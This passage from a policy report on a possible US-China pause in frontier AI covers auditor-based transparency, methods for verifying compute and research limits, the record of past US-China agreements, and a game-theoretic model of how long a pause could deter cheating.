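Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss the full evidence. When METR could talk to more experts about the report, they raised many points that the small group had missed. In a separate exercise, a single employee tested a company's safeguards from inside for three weeks and had to hide how it was going from his manager.

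This is good evidence that secrecy makes a new danger harder to understand. It is weaker evidence against filtered transparency, because METR relied largely on voluntary answers to a questionnaire, whereas the auditors in the AI Futures Project's proposal would work on site with enough access to judge the research for themselves. They would still share METR's other problem, that the few people who knew the facts could not discuss them with anyone else.

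Cotra does not expect total transparency, because it would expose extremely valuable company secrets and require the United States to give up much of its lead over China. She thinks a more limited system based on outside auditors is more likely, and she is optimistic about how far it could go, especially if auditors work inside the companies. METR is already trying to develop such a system. Her argument is best read as a warning about what is lost when information is filtered, and as a reason to keep redactions few and let auditors consult outside experts.

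### Who would prefer which

The AI Futures Project expects leading American companies and much of the executive branch to oppose total transparency because it would give company secrets to competitors and useful information to a geopolitical rival.

A filter would help the companies a lot. Anthropic and Google could not simply download OpenAI's latest methods, though OpenAI's staff would probably still take some ideas with them when they changed jobs. American officials would gain less, because the Chinese government would have its own auditors inside. Congress might even find those auditors harder to accept than publication. A senator could defend publication as openness to the world, but to defend the auditors would have to explain why Chinese officials could see American research that American voters could not.

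The first reason for Beijing to prefer a filter is legal. China's secrecy law covers scientific and technical matters as well as military ones, and a revision in force since May 2024 added rules on "work secrets", information that is sensitive but not formally classified. In 2023 China widened its counter-espionage law to cover documents and data related to national security. A Chinese engineer who answered an American auditor's question could therefore be taking a serious personal risk. Xi could authorise the disclosure, or the legislature could change the law, but unless the exception were very clear, officials would have good reason to refuse any request they were unsure about.

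China's military is a harder problem. Beijing encourages companies and universities to share technology with the military, so an auditor looking for forbidden training might find a defence project. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be most dangerous for states where the government controls the press, and the military owns the sites and helps keep the regime in power. An American auditor might also learn about corruption or disagreement within the party. A filter would keep such discoveries from the public, but the American government would still learn about them. China could separate military work from frontier laboratories before the auditors arrived, but then Washington would worry again about forbidden training on military computers.

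Redaction would do most to reduce the embarrassment of political tuning, which Chinese companies use to make their models respect the party's values. Guidance that TC260 published in 2024 told companies to keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering content, along with banks of test questions. Total transparency could let anyone see how a company had trained a model to avoid a subject, which might particularly interest Chinese readers. Under filtered transparency, the two governments could agree to leave political training out of public reports, as long as auditors could check that nobody was using this exemption to hide something dangerous.

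DeepSeek and other Chinese companies already publish the weights of leading models, with papers explaining how they trained them, and foreign researchers have studied which political questions the models avoid. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries do. Many Chinese engineers would therefore find open research more familiar than American engineers at closed companies would.

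But the companies choose what to publish, usually after finishing a model, and they often leave out training data, failed experiments and their current work. A live record of research, with American auditors checking that it was complete, would be a much larger step. Even Liu Chong, who wants a common language for AI risk, would not make either side share its core technology.

A filter would also give Beijing less in return for letting in much the same foreign auditors, because Chinese auditors would see American algorithms but Chinese companies could not openly use them. Chinese leaders might prefer publication if they wanted to catch up with the United States, or the filter if they worried more about embarrassment at home.

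The interests of China's leaders may also differ from the country's. One reader of the scenario objected that the AI Futures Project explains why the deal would benefit China, but not why Xi and his inner circle would accept a treaty that might reduce their own power. Total transparency would make that conflict worse, because the Chinese public would learn more about how officials regulated and used AI. Filtered transparency would expose less of the officials' conduct.

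It is therefore too early to say that filtered transparency would be easier to accept, although it probably would be for American companies. For Washington and Beijing, the most difficult condition may be the foreign auditors, who would be there with or without a filter. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* research agenda leaves open how the Chinese Communist Party would view such a deal, and whether filtered transparency might be much easier to achieve politically while keeping many of the benefits.

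The two governments could test filtered transparency on older models at little risk. Auditors from both countries could examine one American model and one Chinese model, then write a full report on each. Each government would mark what it would remove from both reports. If a scientist could still judge the models' safety from what was left, filtered transparency would look much more practical. If officials removed all the important information, negotiators would know that before either side had promised to slow down. The test would not show what officials would hide about their newest models, but a government unwilling to discuss an old model would be very unlikely to discuss its newest ones.

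Bucknall and colleagues find that verification methods and shared protocols are among the more suitable subjects for rivals to cooperate on. They still see risks, such as revealing sensitive information or letting one side plant a hidden flaw in jointly built equipment. They cite the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment as a precedent. American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, which helped the two governments agree on how to check limits on testing.

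A change of leader might also make an agreement easier. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty at home can lead adversaries to agree on arms control. Adversaries that had expected each other to cheat take a calculated risk and choose intensive verification. If that applies here, a new American president in 2029 could make strict inspections more acceptable, though the uncertainty might make Beijing doubt that the president would keep the deal.

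### Checking research without reading all of it

The trade-off would be much milder if inspectors could detect a violation without learning anything else. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research, intended mostly for MIRI's draft agreement. Several could also work under filtered transparency.

The most promising way to reduce exposure is an AI system that would read a laboratory's code, experiment logs and research documents. It would alert human inspectors only if it found something forbidden, so they would not have to read the rest. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this would raise the chance of catching a cheat without exposing much more to a rival. An alert could still reveal a secret, but a daily "yes" or "no" would reveal much less than engineers taking notes on site. In its research agenda, the AI Futures Project also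 favours faster work on audits that protect secrets.

Such a reviewer doesn't exist yet in a form that rivals could trust. Inspectors would need proof that the laboratory had given it all the code, and that nobody had tricked it or trained it to miss violations. Each government would probably distrust a reviewer built by the other. The two governments could run one reviewer from each country on the same code, provided neither reviewer could send out anything beyond its agreed alerts.

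Older methods are easier to start with. Laboratories could keep records for inspectors to request later, and several employees from different departments could each sign a statement that no banned work was under way. Scher warns that such statements would do little against a skilled cheat. Auditors could also work at a laboratory full time, as American inspectors have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. However, they would learn far more than an automated reviewer would reveal, and foreign auditors at a frontier laboratory would be learning it on behalf of a rival.

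Monitoring large data centres could also help catch research done elsewhere. Suppose a hidden team discovers a better way to train models but has only a few chips. To use the discovery in a large model, the team may need a big data centre that inspectors already monitor. Reviewers there could check whether a training run used an unfamiliar method and ask where it came from. This could keep the team from benefiting much from its discovery, though it would not prevent the discovery itself.

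Counting chips would not be enough to enforce a ban on research. Scher cites a study that found about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. MIRI's draft would allow the equivalent of sixteen H100s outside monitored buildings. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so serious researchers would eventually need more chips, but a small team could do a lot of useful work before then.

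Inspectors would therefore have to watch people as well as machines. Scher thinks probably thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier AI, few enough to make interviews practical. He also proposes rewards for whistleblowers, asylum for them and their families, and international search warrants. These methods would expose fewer algorithms than filtered transparency, but Beijing might find them harder to accept because they would encourage Chinese citizens to report their own government to foreigners. A Chinese official might sit in on interviews to prevent abuse, but scientists would then be less likely to admit anything.

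If AI systems take over most research, inspectors would have fewer people to question, and a covert project might need little more than computers and a capable model. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, because inspectors can't review code or monitor chips in a building they don't know exists.

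## How earlier US-China commitments fared

Even with thorough inspections, an agreement would last only if both governments chose to keep it. Their record with each other is mixed. China has admitted foreign inspectors to its chemical plants for decades, but it broke off security talks with the United States in 2022 and again in 2024 because of disputes over Taiwan. The United States has left two major agreements that China also joined.

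### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

In the early 2010s, hackers linked to the Chinese state broke into American companies and stole designs and other trade secrets. The US government objected mainly to theft that helped Chinese companies compete, since both governments spy on each other for national security. During Xi's state visit in September 2015, President Barack Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial gain, according to The American Presidency Project's transcript, but the commitment still allowed spying for national security.

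The pledge did not provide for inspectors. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* describes a senior dialogue that would meet twice a year to review how promptly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. The dialogue could show whether officials were cooperating, but to learn whether the hacking had stopped, Washington had to rely on its own intelligence and on the security companies that investigate break-ins. Obama himself sounded unsure when he asked, beside Xi, "Are words followed by action?" (Los Angeles Times, 2015).

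FireEye, one of those security companies, tried to answer him. Its *Redline Drawn* (2016) examined 72 groups that it suspected of working in China or for Chinese interests, and found 262 successful intrusions from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them into American networks. Intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Security executives and government advisers took these findings as a sign that Beijing was keeping its word, according to a Reuters story in Fortune, *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

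The timing makes that doubtful, because the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. Intrusions dropped again shortly before Xi's visit, which FireEye thought might have been an attempt to avoid bad publicity. It attributed the overall change to Xi's reorganisation of the army, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure. The United States had indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014, and just before the summit it let Beijing know that it was preparing sanctions. Lawfare argued that the exposure had also helped Xi, who wanted to stop officials and soldiers from using state resources for their own purposes, which would mean that he was already doing what he pledged to do.

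The hacking also didn't stop. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. In several cases FireEye saw no data leave the network. In another case, hackers inside an American technology company's network collected files on navigation software, which could have helped either a Chinese company or the Chinese army. The pledge banned theft to help companies but not theft to help the military, so an investigator who caught the hackers still might not know whether they had violated the pledge. Segal added in *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* that the remaining hackers might have become harder to detect. Some had apparently changed targets. The security company Kaspersky reported that Chinese hacking of Russian defence, nuclear and aviation companies had nearly tripled in early 2016.

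The talks that followed went fairly well at first. Officials agreed on how to request help with cybercrime and planned joint exercises, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In August 2016, 11 months after the summit, China said that a cybercrime hotline was working. But the dialogue lapsed after an October 2017 session, and a trade war began the following year. In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two men with hacking companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security, and American officials said the hacking violated the 2015 pledge. Beijing denied it. On the most favourable reading, China largely complied for a year or two, while compliance suited Xi and Washington could credibly threaten sanctions.

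### Inspectors in Chinese chemical plants

China's experience with the Chemical Weapons Convention is more encouraging. The treaty, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires members to declare plants that make or use certain chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then visit some of these plants. By the end of 2024 China had received 701 inspections, more than any other member, including 508 at civilian industrial sites, according to *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), published by China's State Council Information Office. An AI agreement that sent foreign inspectors into Chinese workplaces would therefore have a precedent, though none of the Chinese scholars' proposals for AI includes such inspections.

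China gave up little by joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty banned weapons that Beijing said it did not want, and it restricted trade in some chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave China's large chemical industry a reason to want membership. It also requires Japan to provide whatever is necessary to destroy the large numbers of chemical weapons its army left in China during the Second World War. By September 2024, the two countries had destroyed more than 105,000 of over 127,000 declared items under international verification, according to the OPCW (2024). Beijing complains that Japan has missed four deadlines, and it would have much weaker grounds for complaint without the treaty.

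The inspectors work for an international body, and a member can refuse individual inspectors in advance. Beijing would probably find this easier to accept than American auditors who report to Washington. The visits are also brief and fairly rare. China had received 75 industrial inspections since 2018, according to a Chinese paper published by the OPCW (2023), or roughly 15 a year for a country with thousands of chemical plants. Companies can protect confidential information because an inspector can usually confirm that a plant makes no nerve agent without learning its most valuable process. An AI auditor who had to watch a training run for months would see far more of a company's confidential information.

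These visits have not resolved American suspicions about what China does elsewhere. In 2001 the State Department concluded that China had an active programme to develop chemical weapons and possibly an undeclared stockpile, according to NTI's *China Chemical Overview*. It softened that judgement in 2005. In 2025 it said that China appeared to be violating the treaty through research on pharmaceutical-based agents and toxins with both civilian and military uses, according to The Washington Times (2025).

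To resolve such suspicions, any member of the treaty can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory at short notice. No country has ever done so, perhaps because it lacked evidence, wanted to protect its intelligence sources or feared a similar demand in return. China's record therefore shows that it will admit inspectors to sites it has declared, but provides little evidence of whether it would admit them to an undeclared building, as a search for a covert AI project would require.

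### Arms control, Taiwan and the telephone

Nuclear weapons are a less encouraging case. In 2019 and 2020 the first Trump administration tried to bring China into its arms control negotiations with Russia. Beijing refused because it had a few hundred warheads, while the United States and Russia each had several thousand. In July 2020 Fu Cong, then China's chief arms control official, said China would gladly join if the United States cut its arsenal to the size of China's.

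China broke no promise by refusing, but its refusal matters for AI because it was rejecting limits that might have kept it in an inferior position. It then built more weapons, and the Pentagon estimated that it had more than 600 warheads by mid-2024. In November 2026, a Straits Times headline accompanying Ng's report from Shenzhen said that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin had ended a summit "with calls for fewer nuclear weapons". Beijing may be more willing to talk now that it has more weapons to bargain with, but a call for fewer weapons falls well short of an agreement on which countries would destroy theirs.

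In August 2022, Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, a self-governing island that Beijing claims as its territory. Three days after she arrived, China cancelled talks between senior commanders, the annual defence policy talks and meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended cooperation on climate change, narcotics, crime and the return of illegal migrants. Climate talks resumed within months, but military talks took much longer. They were still suspended when they would have been most useful, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon and China's defence minister declined a call about it. Biden and Xi agreed to restore military talks in November 2023, and the two countries' top officers spoke that December, more than 16 months after the break.

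The two governments held a rare round of nuclear talks on 6 November 2023. Sun Xiaobo, who now handles AI for the Foreign Ministry, led the Chinese delegation. China declined a second round and in July 2024 announced that it had suspended discussion of one. DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024) quotes the ministry saying that American arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere". *Arms control consultations with US halted* (Wang, 2024), a Chinese account, presents the suspension as a response to repeated protests that Washington had ignored, and calls on Washington to respect China's core interests.

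Taiwan may have been only part of the reason for the suspension. In January 2024 a White House official was already urging Beijing to respond to American ideas on reducing nuclear risks. Analysts cited in a Reuters story carried by DZRH News (2024) saw China joining Russia in refusing to discuss nuclear limits with Washington. China was building up its arsenal, so it had little reason to hurry, and it could cite the arms sales to justify stopping the talks. Biden and Xi still issued their statement on human control of nuclear weapons four months after the suspension.

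Beijing has repeatedly broken off security talks and military exchanges over US arms sales to Taiwan. When Washington agreed to sell Taiwan 150 fighter aircraft in 1992, China stopped attending talks on Middle East arms sales among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. It also suspended military exchanges with the United States after large arms packages in 2008 and 2010. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 commits Washington to making defensive weapons available to Taiwan, so anyone designing an AI agreement should expect another sale, and probably several, while it is in force.

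China does not suspend everything, however. The list of suspensions it announced in 2022 left out trade, and OPCW inspections continued. When the Trump administration approved more than $11 billion of arms for Taiwan in December 2025, Beijing imposed sanctions on American defence companies but kept the trade truce it had reached that autumn. Beijing has mostly suspended things that Washington wanted more than Beijing did. An incident channel would be at risk of suspension if Beijing saw it as a favour to the Americans. An agreement that held back American AI would be less likely to be suspended, provided China's leaders feared American AI enough to value the restraint.

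### Soybeans and rare earths

The "Phase One" trade deal of January 2020 contained the most measurable promise, because anyone could check it against published trade statistics. China agreed to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, calculated that China bought only about 58% of the total it had promised, and none of the extra $200 billion.

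The targets were ambitious from the start, and then the pandemic disrupted trade. Boeing was also selling few aircraft because its 737 MAX had been grounded after two crashes. Beijing carried out many smaller parts of the deal, such as opening its market further to foreign financial companies. But the deal gave it little incentive to make up the shortfall. The United States kept most of its tariffs throughout, so full compliance would have brought little relief. The deal let Washington impose new tariffs if consultations failed, but the Biden administration only complained.

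The current truce requires less of both countries and has worked better. It followed a dispute that began in September 2025, when the United States extended its export restrictions to many subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Ten days later China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened an additional tariff of 100%. Trump and Xi agreed to the truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October. Each country suspended its newest measures for a year, the United States cut some tariffs, and China promised to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year.

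Bessent said in September 2026 that Beijing was meeting its soybean commitment but falling short on a separate pledge to buy other farm goods, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), by ChinaTechNews.com. He still extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) reports that China was preparing tariff cuts on corn, wheat, dairy and meat. The cuts seemed designed to help China reach the $17 billion of farm purchases that the White House says it promised. The two governments therefore treated the shortfall as something to fix rather than as grounds for leaving the truce. A new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to Ng.

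In 2025, both governments learned how quickly the other could hurt them. American factories need rare earths, Chinese exporters need American customers, and either government can bring back its restrictions within days. Each also has something to gain at home. One consultant told Ng that farm sales would help Trump in agricultural states after Republican losses in the midterm elections. The arrangement is still weak. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new curbs on AI chips, the unfinished tariff deal and the changed politics in Washington among the tests facing the arrangement. The arrangement's short duration limits what either side can lose by trusting the other, but it also gives each regular chances to threaten to leave.

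### How reliable America looks from Beijing

Americans usually ask whether China would keep an agreement. Chinese officials ask the same about the United States, and they have good examples.

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 is the most damaging precedent. China was a party to it, along with the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Germany. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and intrusive inspections in return for sanctions relief. It dismantled about two-thirds of its centrifuges and shipped almost all of its enriched uranium abroad before most of the relief arrived. International inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was keeping to the limits. Trump withdrew anyway in May 2018, arguing that the limits would expire too soon and did not cover missiles. The United States later penalised Chinese companies for carrying and buying Iranian oil, so its withdrawal directly hurt China,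 which had helped negotiate the deal.

The Paris Agreement on climate change may embarrass American negotiators more, because it began as a success for the two countries. Obama and Xi formally joined it together in Hangzhou in September 2016. Nine months later, Trump announced that the United States would leave. The withdrawal took effect in November 2020, Biden rejoined the agreement in early 2021, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025. China has stayed in, though it sets its own climate target and faces no penalty for missing it.

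Defenders of the US record fairly point out that Obama submitted neither agreement to the Senate, and that Trump had campaigned openly against both. This offers Beijing limited comfort, because a determined president can also leave a ratified treaty, though doing so is more embarrassing. The Senate approved the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and Washington still left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating.

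Chinese officials also believe the United States broke a promise about Taiwan. In a joint communiqué of August 1982, the United States said that it did not seek a long-term policy of arms sales to the island and intended to reduce them gradually, but sales have continued. Washington replies that its commitment always depended on China pursuing a peaceful settlement. So when Beijing suspends talks over an arms sale, it believes it is responding to an American breach, while Americans think it is using unrelated talks as leverage. Neither side is likely to persuade the other, and an AI agreement that tried to settle the dispute would probably never be signed.

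### Comparing the cases

| Commitment | Verification | Reciprocity | Link to Taiwan | Domestic cost | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber pledge, 2015 | Intelligence and private investigators | Same rule for both, aimed mainly at China | None | Low, since Xi was already curbing freelance hackers | Hacking fell, but Washington alleged a breach by 2018 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | International inspections of declared sites | Same rules for all members | None | Low, for weapons China said it did not want | Inspections continue, with American doubts about hidden research |
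| Nuclear talks, 2023–24 | None needed for talks | Both would talk, but China had far fewer weapons | Direct | Low for talks, high for limits | One round, then suspension |
| Military channels | Each side sees whether the other answers | Equal | Direct | Low | Cut in August 2022, restored from late 2023 |
| Phase One, 2020 | Public trade statistics | Purchases by China, while most US tariffs stayed | None | Moderate, as buyers had to change suppliers | China missed the target by a wide margin |
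| Trade truce, 2025 | Public rules and statistics | Each suspends measures that hurt the other | None so far | Moderate to keep, high to break | Extended to January 2027 despite shortfalls |
| Iran nuclear deal | Intrusive international inspections | Nuclear limits for sanctions relief | None | High in Washington, where many in Congress opposed it | United States left in 2018 |
| Paris Agreement | Countries' own reports, with expert review | Each country sets its own target | China suspended US climate talks in 2022 | High in Washington | United States left twice |

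The trade truce and the chemical treaty have lasted, and China would lose something by leaving either one. Phase One gave China little that it could lose, and Trump thought the United States would do better outside the Iran deal. The quality of verification does not explain the difference, since inspectors can detect a violation but cannot give a government a reason to comply. Everyone could see that China was missing its Phase One target, and inspectors could see that Iran was meeting its limits, but neither agreement survived as written.

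Most of these commitments also failed publicly. Beijing announced its suspensions in 2022 and 2024 at press briefings, and Trump announced his withdrawals on television. Secret cheating is at issue only in the cyber pledge and the chemical treaty. This record suggests that negotiators should worry about a government openly suspending inspections until the other side behaves better at least as much as about covert projects, which much of the writing on AI agreements reasonably concentrates on. A suspension as long as the break in military contacts would last 16 months, more than twice the average lag between American and Chinese models. The agreement could discourage this by ending the other side's limits whenever inspections stopped, so that China would have to decide whether a protest over Taiwan was worth freeing American companies from their limits.

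These cases are few, and in most of them several things changed at once, so they can't be used to estimate how likely China or the United States would be to keep an AI agreement. The earlier commitments also required much less. No one thought that a delay in buying soybeans could decide the contest between the two countries. Under a ceiling on frontier AI, each country would have to give up more to keep its promise than in any case in the table, and would gain more by breaking it first.

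A breach of an AI agreement could also be harder to remedy. When China bought too little corn, American officials could complain, wait for the next month's figures and extend the deal while they argued. Iran's breaches after 2019 took place over years, and inspectors measured its uranium for much of that time. If one country used a suspension to train a much more capable model, reimposing a tariff or resuming talks might not restore the earlier balance.

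## Whether either side could cheat before the other could answer

If a breach can't be repaired afterwards, the injured country has to act before the breach succeeds. In 1989, while Washington and Moscow were negotiating START, their treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, a US government assessment divided this job into three tasks: collect information, judge whether any cheating matters strategically, and take countermeasures in time. The economist Gan (2026) asks in *Agreements Have a Clock* how much time two AI rivals would have to complete these tasks.

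A missile treaty can withstand some undetected cheating. If Moscow had hidden fifty missiles, the United States would still have had thousands of warheads to respond with. A secret AI project could leave much less room for error if it produced a superintelligence. The response window is the time a country has to act between the start of its rival's secret advance and the point when that advance becomes decisive. With a nine-month window, the country would respond a month too late if inspectors took six months to find the project, officials took two to agree that the evidence was sound, and companies took two more to restart their own work.

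### What inspectors could check, and how soon

Inspectors would have to check whether known data centres are doing only what their owners declare, and whether any others exist. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, describes chips as the natural place to start because inspectors can measure compute by its speed, its memory or the number of connected machines, and because only a few companies have large amounts of it.

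The table lists the main methods, with the readiness that Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declarations, chip counts and cameras | How many chips a site has, and whether any leave | Could start at once | Misses undeclared sites |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is | Needs new or added hardware | A thief who extracts a chip's secret key can fake its location |
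| Re-running samples of work | Whether a site's records are true | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Hard to build between rivals |
| Slow links between groups of chips | That the chips can't join a large training run | Small changes to existing technology | Someone must guard the wiring |
| Tamper-proof monitors on chips | Whether a chip is doing its declared work | Under two years for one design | Must withstand tampering by a state |
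| Interviews and whistleblowers | Almost any claim | Long precedent | Depends on people's courage |

Slow links hinder large training runs but still let chips serve customers, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while a chatbot's answer is only a little text. Engineers could connect 128 chips to each other with fast links and give the group a very slow link to the outside. The group could then answer customers, but would be nearly useless in a training run spread over thousands of chips.

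Re-running is closer to a financial audit. A data centre records what its chips did, and inspectors repeat a sample of the work and check that the results match. They then calculate whether the unexplained time is enough for a violation. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a month. If inspectors could account for 99% of them and each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, the missing 1% would allow about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice the limit in MIRI's draft. A higher limit would be much easier to check, because a cheat would need to hide far more computation.

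Most of these methods are not ready. Scher and Thiergart thought most needed years of research, but stressed that physical access could often make up for missing technology. In July 2026, 20 months later, Astral Codex Ten still estimated that the equipment for Plan A was one to two years away. That summer's optimism depended on the work of a small field. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop where about 40 people met to plan the work, and says efforts to build up the field are only beginning.

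Companies have started work on some of the tools for verification. Anthropic has promised a prototype that would prove which model weights produced a given answer, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. Such a tool could help an inspector confirm that a data centre is running an approved model. It would also protect the company from insiders who tamper with its models, so companies may develop it without a treaty. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* says engineers would also like to be able to prove that a set of chips is serving customers and not training anything. Amodo reports that pilots exist, though it works on verification and so has an incentive to be optimistic.

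Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also considers verification workable for many AI rules, but makes a large exception for mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. A government may let foreigners monitor a data centre, but it is very unlikely to let them inspect its drones. A limit on training would therefore be easier to verify than the military promise that Bessent reported from Shenzhen.

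### The chips nobody declares

Plan A expects inspectors to trace 98.5% of existing chips, so a government that hid as many as it could might keep about 1.5%. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that its covert project would still need more than a decade to reach superintelligence. One co-author told a reader that the project would be so slow because it would have little compute. It would have the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips, while the world would have about 200 million in early 2029 and use roughly half of them for AI research. Legal research would therefore have about 200 times as much compute as the covert project.

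Half a million H100s are also hard to hide. With its cooling and other equipment, each one draws more than a kilowatt, so together they would need at least 500 megawatts, about as much as a mid-sized power station produces. But newer chips do more work per watt, and a government could spread them over many sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings, and warn that inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

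Chip smuggling gives some reason to doubt the 98.5%. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute and more than Plan A's covert project would need. American sales records don't show where these chips ended up. Beijing could find many of them and declare them, but American inspectors would have little to check the declaration against. The problem should shrink with time, since old chips wear out and 660,000 would be a tiny share of the world's chips by 2029. But smugglers would presumably keep bringing in chips until the deal began.

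Better algorithms are the greater danger in the long run. Astral Codex Ten concedes that a model that now needs a data centre the size of a city might one day need only the computers of a university department. Inspectors couldn't find all such computers, so a deal that doesn't depend on trust would become impossible. A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion asked what would happen if researchers found an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence and showed it only to the two governments. Each could use it without the other knowing. The deal would then last only if both were frightened enough to refrain on their own, which is much harder than agreeing to a pause that each can check.

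### Why a leader's time runs out during a pause

Gan models the most direct form of cheating, in which both countries stop and one secretly starts again. In the model, the leader is six months ahead of the follower, which is close to the present American lead.

The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying is fast when there is a lot to copy. If *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, *G* is the gap in capability, and copying closes a fraction *δ* of the gap each month, the follower moves at speed

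*a* + *δG*.

If the leader stops and *a* stays constant, the follower catches up after

*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ* months.

If copying initially accounts for about 80% of the follower's speed, *T* is roughly twice the original lead. The follower closes the first part of the gap quickly, but then has little left to copy and must do the remaining research itself. In Gan's full version, where research also speeds up as compute grows and models improve, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch a halted leader.

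If both countries honor a pause, the gap between them stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it makes research twice as fast. After two years, each country would have 16 times the compute and could do its own research four times as fast. A follower that started cheating then would catch up in 5.74 months. The time falls by about half rather than three-quarters because copying doesn't speed up. The leader would have over six months less to answer a breach, even though its lead was unchanged.

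### How inspections deter a cheat

Gan assigns a value to each outcome to find out when this ends the agreement. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if they race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, and one that waits while its rival cheats gets 0.6. So each country prefers a mutual pause to a race, but would most like to cheat alone.

Suppose inspectors have a probability *p* of catching the cheat within the response window. If they do, the other country restarts, both end up in the race, and the cheat gets only 1.0. Honesty pays when

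2.5 ≥ (1 − *p*) × 3.2 + *p* × 1.0,

which requires *p* to be at least 32%. This is surprisingly low. A cheat gains 0.7 by succeeding but loses 1.5 by being found out, so even a poor chance of discovery can deter it.

To have a 32% chance of finding a hidden project within 12 months, inspectors need a detection rate of 0.032 a month, or one find every 31 months on average. If they have only 5.74 months, they need a rate of 0.067, about twice as high. Gan sets the price of monitoring so that a rate of 0.056 uses up the entire 1.5 that each country gains from pausing instead of racing, and neither would pay more than that. At that rate, inspectors need 6.89 months to have a 32% chance of finding the project, so cooperation can be sustained only while the response window is at least that long.

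| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring rate needed | Value of the pause after monitoring costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspections could still deter cheating, but their burden would outweigh the benefit of the pause. Both governments would then be better off racing than pausing, even though neither wants a race.

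The date moves a good deal when Gan changes the inputs. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, and inspectors verify it, the pause becomes safer and therefore more valuable. Cheating is then less tempting, and governments can justify more monitoring. Inspectors then need a window of only 5.44 months, and the agreement lasts to month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, they need 3.45 months and cooperation lasts to month 31.8. By then, the three-year pause in the example would end before a cheat could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, inspectors need 13.79 months, but the follower can catch up in 12 even on the first day, so the agreement never starts.

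Bureaucratic delay also shortens the time an agreement can last. Gan's main example assumes that the leader can restart the day it learns of a breach. If restarting takes two months, the last workable date moves eight months earlier, from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

### Against Plan A's five years

Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, from 2035 to 2040. Gan's dates fall well short of that, even with cheaper monitoring. But his main example differs from Plan A in two important ways, which have opposite effects.

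By 2035 the two countries would be far more alike, because Plan A publishes American algorithms and lets China acquire much more compute. Gan finds that similarity shortens the window, because a rival that does its own research isn't limited to what it can copy. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two countries are exactly equal, whichever cheats is ahead immediately, so the window depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. If that is 12 months, Gan's agreement between equals lasts until month 12.4.

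Compute would also grow more slowly. *Plan A* forecasts that it will rise about fivefold a year until 2033, then double every one to three years from 2034, according to figures quoted in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Gan's formula for equal countries shows the effect of slower growth if his other assumptions stay the same.

| Time for compute to double | Last month the agreement is supportable | Response window after five years |
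| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months, Gan's assumption | 12.4 | 0.5 months |
| 9 months | 17.1 | 1.5 months |
| 12 months | 21.9 | 2.4 months |
| 18 months | 31.4 | 4.1 months |
| 36 months | 60.2 | 6.9 months |

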